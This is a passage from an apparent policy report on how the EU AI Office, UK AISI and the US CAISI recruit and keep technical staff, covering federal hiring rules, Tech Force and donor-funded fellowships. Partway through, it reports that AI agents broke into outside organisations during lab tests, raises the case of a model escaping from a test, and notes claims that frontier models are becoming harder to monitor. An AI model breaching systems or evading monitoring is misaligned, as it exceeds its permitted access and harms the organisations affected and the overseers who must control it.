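Supporters of the move reply that an office close to the president gets more attention and perhaps more money. They have some evidence. CAISI's place inside NIST did not protect it from interference in April or June, and its tests had little influence on the dispute over Mythos and Fable, which people close to the president decided. If the White House will make these decisions anyway, it would be better for someone involved to understand the tests. Johnson reported in July, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that the White House was already giving CAISI a larger role in judging which models had new and dangerous abilities.

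Both readings could prove right, since an office can gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it. But working closely with a head of government doesn't have to stop an office from publishing. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the British prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes.

The White House could provide the promised money without waiting for Congress. IFP calculates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off investments. Either source could pay for several more engineers within months. In November, about seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly began to share control of the centre, ABC News still put its budget at $10 million a year.

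## How the EU and the UK staffed their AI bodies

Britain and the EU set up AI bodies at about the same time as the United States, and both bodies now have more staff than CAISI. UK AISI built the largest technical team, although it can't order companies to do anything. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but recruited more slowly, largely because it has to follow the European Commission's hiring rules.

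### Three ways into the Commission

The Commission usually recruits permanent officials through open competitions that serve all the EU institutions. Candidates take several rounds of tests, and those who pass go on a reserve list that departments can hire from. This can take a year or more, and a place on the list doesn't guarantee a job. The system works tolerably for lawyers and economists who want a long career in Brussels, but a machine-learning engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait that long.

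Contract agents can start sooner. A department advertises for a particular skill and hires people on fixed-term contracts, under which they can normally work at the Commission for no more than six years in total. The AI Office has relied heavily on contract agents for its specialists. Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in 2024.

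Seconded national experts are on loan from a government or another public body, which keeps paying their salary while the Commission adds an allowance. Most return home within four years. They know how their own national authorities work, but few governments can spare someone who knows how to test a frontier model.

Even contract hiring takes several months, and the Commission's citizenship rule and informal balancing of nationalities reduce the pool of candidates. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from industry. Managers therefore can't make up for the delay by offering an engineer much higher pay.

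Because of the six-year limit, a specialist who joined on a contract in 2024 has to leave by 2030 unless they win a permanent post. The office could then lose one of the few people who remember how it handled its first cases.

### A safety unit without a head

In autumn 2025, more than a year after the AI Office opened, its safety unit still had no head. The office also lacked a lead scientific adviser, although applications for that job had closed the previous December. Both posts were still vacant after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply to companies on 2 August 2025.

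The Commission chose Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as chief scientific adviser. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported the appointment when enforcement began in summer 2026, so the Commission may have taken up to 19 months after the closing date to choose him. It is less clear whether or when the safety unit got a permanent head.

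The lack of a permanent head for the unit inside the AI Office probably did little legal damage. The Commission as an institution takes the binding decisions, so a company could hardly escape a fine because of the vacancy, and the office could not fine anyone before August 2026. But the office needed the year before that to recruit engineers and build its tests, and a vacancy is most likely to hold back that kind of work. The unit still attracted some strong researchers, including its first member, Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

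### Counting the staff

Published staff counts for the EU's AI Office range from about 30 to more than 140 because they cover different parts of the office and the office has grown.

| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act's rules | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | 35 by the end of 2025 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 53 |
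| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | – |
| Start of enforcement, summer 2026 | – | 36 in the evaluation unit; 71 in the safety and compliance units together | About 40 during 2027 |

The earliest figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules*, in which Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, called the AI Office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people implementing the Act the following year. The office then grew quickly, but not as fast as it had planned. It was to add 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it from about 125 to about 160. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament some months into 2026 that the office had more than 140 people. It had apparently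 grown by about 15, though neither total is exact.

Virkkunen also said that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower number for the evaluation unit, which is almost certainly the same unit. Some people may have left, or only one of the counts may include support staff or experts on loan. On either count, the compliance unit has roughly 30 to 35 people, and the two units together make up about half the office. The rest does other work, such as promoting AI in European industry.

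Adding both of the reported staff increases to the 71 could count some people twice. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press story, described 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. At about the same time, Politis reported that the Commission expected around 40 more contract posts across the two units during 2027. These may well be the same jobs, or the 38 may be the existing safety unit described differently.

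It is also unclear how many of the 53 posts are for frontier AI oversight. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* linked them to a plan to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new systems under supervision, so some of those staff would not oversee frontier models. If the office fills all 40 of the 2027 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

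### Would 160 be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which contrasts that number with the 36 people in post.

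The gap is probably smaller than that contrast suggests. The compliance unit also works on general-purpose models, so 71 is the better starting point. From 111 people at the end of 2027, the office would need to add 49 in three years, or about 16 a year, and replace everyone who leaves. It grew at roughly that rate between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, but that growth was across the whole office.

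A hypothetical workload can help to judge whether 36 people are enough. Suppose the office fully evaluates 30 models a year and each evaluation takes 24 person-weeks, as in the earlier example of an office with 12 reviewers. If everyone works 44 weeks a year, the evaluations occupy about 16 people. If a formal investigation of one company occupies eight people for a year, two investigations would take another 16. That would leave four people to build new tests, read companies' safety reports and prepare for court.

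On these assumptions, testing alone wouldn't justify anything close to 160 staff. The case for that number depends much more on how many companies the office expects to investigate at once and how hard those companies contest the investigations. Pour Demain wants stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to assume a heavy caseload, but the office already has two likely cases after four months.

### Four months of enforcement

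Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models, require changes and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. By 6 December it had sent companies many questions but had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two it seemed closest to investigating.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and turns to its formal powers when those don't settle a concern. If a dialogue leads a company to promise changes that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter, according to Christoph. That could help a small office avoid years of litigation, although someone must then check that the company keeps its promise.

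The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties to test for and reduce systemic risks. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how these developers would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

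A separate inquiry concerns the agents that broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies received formal requests about the breaches in October.

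The Commission asked the companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

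California moved faster, suing OpenAI less than seven weeks after its subpoena. But the state relied on broad laws against unfair business practices, while the Commission has to apply a new statute that exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A larger staff could analyse that argument sooner, but the law would still be unclear.

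It is hard to say how much the shortage of staff has slowed enforcement. Uuk (2026) noted in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that critics in Brussels had complained about its pace and resources. Yet the pace so far resembles that of the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, when it also took some months to open its first cases. Christoph points out that the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law.

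Staffing is likely to matter more once the office has to check what companies tell it. A few lawyers can send the same questions to 30 companies in a week, but testing whether the answers are true takes engineers. These checks are important because the Act does not require a regulator to approve a model before it goes on sale, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify the choice. In November, Uuk summarised an open letter in which Pour Demain and other organisations asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

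The office will also have more models to supervise from 2 August 2027, the date by which providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must generally comply. In the same year, it will be trying to fill 40 posts and train the people it hires.

### Sixty experts and 27 governments

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in summer 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model. The office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

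This avoids some of the Commission's hiring problems, since a professor can advise on a case without leaving a university. But the 60 advisers have other jobs, so they may be unavailable for a month of urgent testing. An employee also still has to arrange secure access to the model, explain the legal limits and turn the findings into evidence. Christoph thought that the pool of independent people qualified to assess frontier models was even thinner than the office's own staff. The office has also put out tenders for outside help, including with evaluating AI agents.

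National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the arrangement a hybrid, in which the EU supervises general-purpose models centrally and member states supervise most AI systems. For example, the AI Office would oversee an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would normally oversee a hospital's AI system that another company built on the same model. If that system went wrong, the authority might need information about the model that only OpenAI and the AI Office had. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur this division of responsibility and could delay a response.

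Many member states were slow to set up national oversight of AI. Euronews (2025) reported that, months before the deadline, it was still unclear which authority would be responsible in at least half of the 27 countries. Some also had no law setting penalties or giving their regulators the necessary powers. That report is now 18 months old, and many of those governments have probably completed these formal steps since.

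Euronews reported that the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises several large technology companies, had grown from 213 to 251 employees. It received 11,091 new cases in the year covered by its report and resolved 10,510, so its number of open cases rose by 581. If a regulator in that position is named an AI authority, it can take on the work only by hiring more staff or neglecting something else.

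EU lawmakers have relieved national authorities of some of this work. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems and made the AI Office responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A small country no longer needs to investigate OpenAI's own products, but the AI Office now has to use much the same staff to supervise both products and models.

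### How UK AISI built its team

UK AISI began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reported for the AI Office. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people. About 90 of them, a little over a third, were technical staff, which shows how much management, policy and administrative work even a research body needs. The American comparisons of its funding with CAISI's imply that it now spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

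The British government gave the institute money and freedom from many civil service routines before it had produced much. The institute could recruit foreigners and pay above normal civil service rates. Its well-known early recruits probably helped to attract others, because researchers like to know who they will be working with.

The UK AI Security Institute's leadership has been more stable than CAISI's. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in 2023 and still held the post in autumn 2025. Oliver Ilott, the first director, left that job in 2025, and an interim director replaced him. The institute kept publishing through the change, perhaps because the chair and the senior scientists stayed.

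By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since credited it with finding vulnerabilities in new models. These results show that a government can build a team whose work frontier developers take seriously. Because the companies decide what to disclose, it is unclear how often a test changed their plans.

### Why a body without powers could hire faster

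A testing body can spend most of its hiring budget on researchers, but an enforcement body also needs people to hear a company's defence, keep evidence in a form a court will accept and check that every step is lawful. The publication Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the EU's AI Office. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that many people at UK AISI may work only on advanced models and don't have to operate within a regulatory system.

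Researchers may also prefer the work at UK AISI, where they can run an experiment, publish it and move on to the next. At the AI Office, they may have to spend months documenting a single test for a case against a company, and may not be free to discuss it. Developers have less reason to be guarded with UK AISI, which can't fine them, so its testers may see more interesting models.

But Britain's money and hiring freedoms probably matter more than the lack of powers. CAISI has no enforcement powers either, and it has stayed small. The Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule would also apply to a research unit that couldn't fine anyone. A government could give a regulator the same money and hiring freedoms. Uuk found it hard to understand why the EU had been so much less ambitious.

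Britain has also put off deciding whether UK AISI should have the power to keep dangerous models off the market. If the institute finds a serious danger now, it can warn the developer, ministers or the public, but it can't block the model. If Parliament gave it that power, it would need many more lawyers, and companies might become less willing to share early models.

### Three bodies, too many differences

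| | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | No head of the safety unit in autumn 2025; chief scientific adviser appointed by summer 2026 | Same chair from 2023 to at least autumn 2025; interim director from 2025 | Two directors replaced in 2026; acting director since July |
| Money | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | About $80 million to $90 million a year | $10 million to $15 million in 2026 |
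| Technical staff | Most of about 40 people in the safety unit in 2026 | About 90 in August 2025 | No published count; perhaps 30 to 40 staff in total |
| Power over companies | Can demand access, require changes and seek fines | None | None |

UK AISI has published more than CAISI and has more money, more engineers and steadier leadership. Any of these advantages could explain the difference in output, and so could the American order to stop publishing. The AI Office differs from both in its powers, its pay scales, its citizenship rule and the institution it belongs to. With three bodies and at least four important differences between them, many explanations fit the facts equally well.

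The bodies also produce different things. In a good year, UK AISI might complete ten useful evaluations, while the AI Office might prepare one case well enough that it leads other companies to comply with the rules. Publication counts would therefore favour UK AISI, and counts of binding orders would favour the AI Office regardless of the quality of its staff.

A body can recruit a strong technical team without any power to punish companies, as UK AISI did. CAISI also lacks that power, but it doesn't have a large team. A legislature can grant strong powers well before the staff to use them are in place, as happened with the EU's AI Office. These three cases don't show how much a permanent director or another $10 million would improve a particular office.

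Changes within one body would give better evidence. If the AI Office fills its 40 posts in 2027, researchers could compare how long it takes to assess companies' replies before and after the new staff arrive. They would have to account for the older models that come under the rules in August of that year, because the extra work could make a better-staffed office look slower.

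## Special hiring powers and fellowships

American agencies can legally bypass many of the hiring rules that slow the AI Office. They can skip parts of the normal competition, pay some specialists more, or borrow people from universities and non-profits. The government has used these powers to recruit hundreds of technical staff since 2021, but more slowly than it planned. The powers mostly speed up selection, and much of the delay comes after a candidate is chosen.

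### Eighty days on paper

About 1.2 million federal employees hold competitive-service jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). To fill one of these jobs, an agency works out what the work involves and advertises the opening on the government's jobs website. Personnel staff then check who is eligible and qualified, rank the applicants and send the best group to a manager, who interviews some of them and chooses one.

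OPM, the government's personnel agency, has a hiring model with 14 steps and a target time for each. GAO reproduced the model in a report on hiring at Homeland Security, using a table that groups the steps into six stages. A "shared list" lets agencies choose from candidates whom another agency has already vetted.

| Stage | Target | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need, analyse the job and write the advertisement | 10 days | A shared list, in part |
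| Receive applications | 10 days | A shared list or an excepted appointment |
| Check, score and rank applicants | 16 days | A shared list or direct hire |
| Interview and choose | 15 days | Very little |
| Make the offer and start the background check | 15 days | Very little |
| Wait for the recruit to start | 14 days | Very little |

The targets add up to 80 days. The average in fiscal year 2024 was 101 days, and in May 2025 the administration told agencies to bring it below 80, as MeriTalk reported. GAO's inspector general found that the agency had missed both its own targets and OPM's when hiring IT staff, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* (2026).

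These averages are only a rough guide, because agencies start counting at different points. FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff* notes that some parts of Homeland Security count from the first advertisement and others from the date they receive an application. OPM's model also allows time to start a background check but not to finish a long one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026.

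The administration's 2025 hiring plan requires agencies to use at least one test of applicants' ability. Many agencies used to rank applicants by questionnaires in which people rated their own skills. The change should help technical offices distinguish engineers who can run a model evaluation from those who only say they can, provided the agency has someone who can design and mark the test.

Other changes added work to hiring. Most job advertisements had to include four essay questions, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's policies. Each agency must also have a committee approve every vacancy it fills. From January to October 2025, a hiring freeze covered most civilian jobs, with exceptions for areas such as national security, so faster ways of choosing people did not help agencies fill the frozen jobs.

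### What the shortcuts skip, and what they cost

A hiring authority is a legal power to fill posts by a particular route. The simplest for technical jobs is direct hire, which lets an agency hire without ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference, the priority the law gives many former members of the armed forces. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that managers can select qualified people as they find them.

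OPM first allowed direct hire for science and technology jobs across the government in 2018. It added data science in 2023, according to Federal Times (2023). OPM later extended the authority to the end of 2028, though FedScoop noted that it can end the authority sooner. A separate authority for AI jobs followed at the end of December 2023. In an OPM memo, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies that they could still use direct hire for AI posts.

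If the other stages ran on schedule, skipping the ranking stage would save about 16 of the 80 days. Managers may save more by making an offer to the first good candidate instead of waiting for an advertisement to close. This approach mainly disadvantages veterans, who lose their priority, and applicants the manager never considers. A recruit can still get an ordinary permanent job, so this is probably the best special hiring route for an AI testing office.

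Excepted appointments are outside the competitive service, so an agency can usually skip the standard advertising and ranking of applicants. When OPM approved direct hire for AI jobs, it also allowed temporary excepted appointments for AI work (Government Executive, *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI*, 2024). Many excepted jobs have an end date, and the people in them often have to compete for a permanent one. Most excepted employees who aren't veterans must also serve two years before they can appeal a dismissal, compared with one year in the competitive service.

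Since 2023 agencies have been able to make fixed-term appointments of up to 10 years for some scientific and technical projects, according to Government Executive (2024). That is long enough for someone to build a set of tests, use it on several generations of models and train a successor.

Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants without competition, usually for a year or less at a time or for occasional days of work. For example, a biologist might spend three weeks checking the marking guide for a test of dangerous AI capabilities. But agencies may not use these appointments to do the work of regular employees or cover staff shortages, so an office can't legally use them to replace permanent engineers it has failed to recruit. Consultants also generally can't manage staff.

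An agency can combine some of these routes with separate powers to raise pay. It can offer recruitment and retention bonuses on its own authority, but needs OPM's approval for special pay rates and for "critical pay". Critical pay can raise a salary to roughly $250,000, though an AI company might still pay four times as much. The law allows critical pay for no more than 800 posts across the government.

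Bonuses can also go to people they weren't meant for. CISA received more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024 to retain employees with scarce cyber skills, but an inspector general's audit found that it paid some of the money to people without those skills, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). The agency also kept poor records and made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules didn't permit. The $138 million averages about $28 million a year, slightly more than the administration requested for the whole of CAISI in 2027.

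### The AI hiring drive

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to recruit more AI specialists quickly. They hired about 250 people in the following year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The increase was small for a government with more than a million civilian employees. An even split among the two dozen largest agencies would have given each about ten people.

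The drive aimed to help agencies use AI as well as oversee it, so the total of 250 counts an engineer who improves the software for processing veterans' benefits the same as one who tests frontier models. The total also counts arrivals and doesn't show how many were still in government a year or two later.

### Homeland Security's separate pay system

The Department of Homeland Security went further and used a power Congress gave it in 2014 to build its own personnel system for cyber specialists, the Cyber Talent Management System (CTMS). The department could set its own pay scale, test applicants' skills directly and ignore the usual rules about qualifications and grades. When the system opened in November 2021, its normal pay ceiling was the vice president's salary, then $255,800.

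Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) reported from internal documents that the department had hired four people by August 2022. The department had hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September, and it ended that fiscal year with 21 hires. The total reached about 80 in April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

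Hiring then picked up. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* gives later totals of 345 offers and 189 employees, so about 55% of offers had led to someone starting work. Some of the other candidates may still have been waiting for clearance. At that rate, the planned 150 offers would have led to about 82 hires in the first year, roughly four times the actual number.

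| Date | People hired through CTMS |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 |
| September 2022 | 21 |
| April 2023 | About 80 |
| About 2024 | 189 |
| Latest inspector general's review | Several hundred, against an estimate of 2,000 |

Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, admitted that it had taken too long to start and that early hiring was slower than expected. Federal News Network reported that only three parts of the department were using the system then, so some of the shortfall came from low adoption. The inspector general's review, summarised in FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, also blamed inconsistent hiring practices, private-sector pay and complicated clearance requirements for the department's wider trouble finding cyber and AI staff.

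Giving an AI office its own pay scale could take years. Congress can pass the law in a few months, but officials then have to write the rules, design the tests and persuade managers to use them. The Department of Homeland Security took seven years to do this for its Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS). An AI office might do better to use direct hire immediately and ask for a special pay scale later.

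### The dismissals of 2025

In February and March 2025, agencies dismissed roughly 25,000 probationary employees. In March, courts ordered some agencies to reinstate employees, but higher courts suspended those orders in April. In September, a federal judge in California ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals but did not order a general reinstatement.

New employees were easy to dismiss because they had few rights of appeal. Probation in the competitive service normally lasts one year, so anyone brought in by direct hire during the AI hiring drive after mid-February 2024 was still on probation when the dismissals began. If hiring was fairly even from October 2023 to October 2024, this group made up about two-thirds of the direct hires. Nobody hired through an excepted appointment during the drive had completed two years of service.

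That calculation gives the number at risk. Fewer people presumably lost their jobs, because agencies could protect those they considered essential, and some AI specialists must have been among them. Others may have left voluntarily after seeing what happened to their colleagues.

CTMS had attracted specialists to government with higher pay, but they were even more exposed to dismissal because they serve an initial period of three years before gaining job security. Almost all of them had joined after February 2022. CISA, one of the system's main users, lost about 130 people in the first round of dismissals.

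The wider cuts went beyond probationary staff. Almost 20,000 technology employees left under pressure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Many were probably experienced people who took offers to resign or retire early.

The episode may also have made later recruitment harder. Engineers who might have accepted a lower salary for interesting work and job security now have less reason to expect that security. An April 2025 executive order weakened that expectation further by ending probationary employees' jobs at the end of their probation unless the agency certifies that they should stay. An office could therefore lose a good engineer because a manager was busy or the agency had no head, and nobody signed the certification.

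### Tech Force

In December 2025, ten months after the first dismissals, the administration started recruiting technologists again. OPM, together with the White House budget and science offices and other agencies, announced the US Tech Force, which offers two-year government jobs, mostly to early-career engineers. Its first target was 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March 2026.

OPM advertises centrally, checks the applicants and gives agencies shared lists of candidates, which should remove much of the early hiring work. It released the first two lists, for software engineers and data engineers, in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026).

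| Date | Tech Force recruits |
|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| 17 November 2026 | About 500 at work |

In late May, 95% of the people OPM had hired were not yet working. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on 2 June that 1,829 vetted technology candidates were available immediately through Tech Force and other programmes, so candidates were not the main shortage. The agencies still had to choose them, check them and give them somewhere to work.

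Hiring has since been much faster. In May the programme's director hoped for 300 to 500 workers by the end of the summer (FedScoop, 2026), and the programme reached 500 by mid-November. From June to November it added nearly 90 people a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year after the earliest date OPM had suggested. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, thinks the programme is "going really well", and OPM insists that it will meet the goal.

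FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) also describes the obstacles. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about how long onboarding takes. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on leave over the post. His complaint suggests that at least some of these jobs did not use direct hire, which would have removed the preference.

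Five hundred engineers would replace only 2.5% of the technology employees who left. The new hires may have more current skills than some of those who left, but they don't know the government's older systems.

Tech Force also does little to ease the particular shortage at CAISI. Young software engineers could build test environments and tools for reading transcripts, freeing senior staff for harder work, but the engineers would still need an experienced evaluator to tell them what to test and whether to believe the results. Kupor has said that OPM plans more recruitment for individual departments, like its separate programme for NASA. A recruitment round for model testers, with a biologist and a security specialist helping to choose the candidates, would suit CAISI better than a general list of software engineers.

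### CAISI's three routes

In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to work with it through federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre had offices in Washington and San Francisco, so people in the AI industry wouldn't necessarily have to move across the country.

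CAISI could use direct hire for many of its federal jobs, but none of its teams was recruiting at the end of September 2026.

A guest researcher usually stays on another employer's payroll while working with NIST scientists under a written agreement. This arrangement could suit a university chemist who wants to spend six months designing a test, and it costs the centre much less than a new post. But a guest can't make decisions on the government's behalf, and an AI company may refuse to let another organisation's employee see an unreleased model. The centre would need to arrange that access with the developer first.

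Collaborations with non-profits can supply a finished test or a team that CAISI could not afford to keep, but they have already caused political trouble. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST to question how it was choosing outside groups for research on AI safety. They worried that it had not announced a competition or explained how it would judge the quality of the work. An office that skips a slow selection process to get help quickly needs another way to show that it chose fairly.

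### Who pays a fellow, and who gives the orders

Fellowships and secondments bring people in for a limited time. The host office usually directs their daily work, but a different organisation may pay them.

| Programme | Who pays | Who supervises the work | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home organisation, the agency or both | The agency | Up to two years, with a possible extension of two more |
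| Presidential Innovation Fellows | The federal government | The host agency | One year, with possible extensions |
| Tech Force | The federal government | The agency | Two years |
| TechCongress | TechCongress, from donations | A congressional office | About a year |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, from donations | The host office | Up to two years |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and approved non-profits, but not with companies. If a university pays a machine-learning researcher $220,000 a year and CAISI can afford only $150,000, they can agree that CAISI will reimburse $150,000 and the university will cover the rest. The researcher keeps the university job and salary while working at CAISI.

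A researcher on such a loan must follow most federal ethics rules, including the ban on working on matters that affect their own finances or their home employer's. They must normally have worked for that employer for at least 90 days before the loan, which stops a donor from creating a non-profit job and immediately lending its holder to an agency.

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme has brought experienced technologists into agencies since 2012. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, employs the fellows, and the agencies where they work generally reimburse GSA. GSA started a new class in 2026 to fill what it described as critical skills gaps. Because the government pays the fellows, donor influence is not a concern, but they have to accept something close to a government salary.

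TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. It began with two fellows in 2016 and now places larger groups. Fellows can help write CAISI's budget, question its director and notice when a bill assigns it a task it can't do, though they can't test models for it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began placing fellows a few years after TechCongress, works with federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress and concentrates on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

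Cohorts in all of these programmes are small compared with Tech Force's. The US Digital Corps, a two-year government programme for early-career technologists, took 70 fellows in 2024. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reported a graduation in July 2026, probably of this class. Graduation does not show whether fellows stayed in government afterwards.

The administration has closed some similar routes. In February 2025 President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into government since the 1970s. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built software for other agencies. The US Digital Service, another source of experienced engineers, had already become the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, and some of its staff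 left.

By June 2026, OPM was again using shared job postings, websites for students, and technology fellowships, as the Biden administration had (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). The government had dismantled part of its recruiting system and started rebuilding it within about a year. Recruiters who knew universities and agencies well may have left in the meantime.

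### The argument over outside money

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. The foundation was particularly concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics thought the fellows would push policymakers to focus on those risks rather than on present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that strict licensing could protect the leading AI companies, some of which had links to the foundation.

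That December, Politico described a similar arrangement in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Critics' objection was simpler in this case because the companies had an obvious interest in the laws those offices were writing.

Defenders of the fellowships reply that the host office chooses its fellows and directs their work, and that neither the donor nor the organisation running the programme tells them what to recommend. Fellows in agencies are also subject to federal ethics rules. Congress and the agencies rarely have the money to hire such people themselves, so an office that turned a fellow away might have nobody on its staff who understood AI, and would then depend even more on companies' lobbyists to explain it.

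The ethics rules address only part of the criticism. They can stop a fellow from working on a decision that would make the fellow or their employer richer. They don't count a donor's opinion about AI as a financial interest, and a rule that did would be hard to write. A donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by supporting a programme that tends to select people who already share the donor's concerns. Fellows may also hesitate to offend an organisation that could fund their next job.

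But other experts have opinions and connections too. An engineer who spent five years at an AI company brings its assumptions and may hope to return. For an office that tests models, money from a developer seems the more serious problem, because a favourable result can be worth a great deal to that company. A foundation worried about AI risk is more likely to affect which dangers the office studies first. The office can reduce both problems by publishing who pays each fellow, using several funders and leaving decisions about particular companies to permanent staff.

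Tech Force shows that government salaries don't remove industry's influence either. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports that more than 20 technology companies are helping to recruit and manage the first group, and that some are lending their own early-career managers. The encyclopedia article *United States Tech Force* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners and says that recruits may be on leave from a company and keep their shares in it.

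Most of these engineers will work on ordinary government software, where the conflict of interest may be slight. It would be serious if someone on leave from Nvidia helped BIS define which chips need an export licence. Ethics law should keep that person off such work, so before accepting a recruit like this, an AI office would have to check whether there was enough other useful work for them to do.

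### What a two-year stay can build

Short stays reduce the capacity of an office whose tests take months to learn. In the earlier example of an invented office with 12 reviewers, assume that a new reviewer needs six months to become fully useful. Each departure leaves a post empty for 101 days, the average federal hiring time in 2024.

| Length of stay | Share of the time a post has a fully useful reviewer | Average number in an office of 12 |
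|---|---|---|
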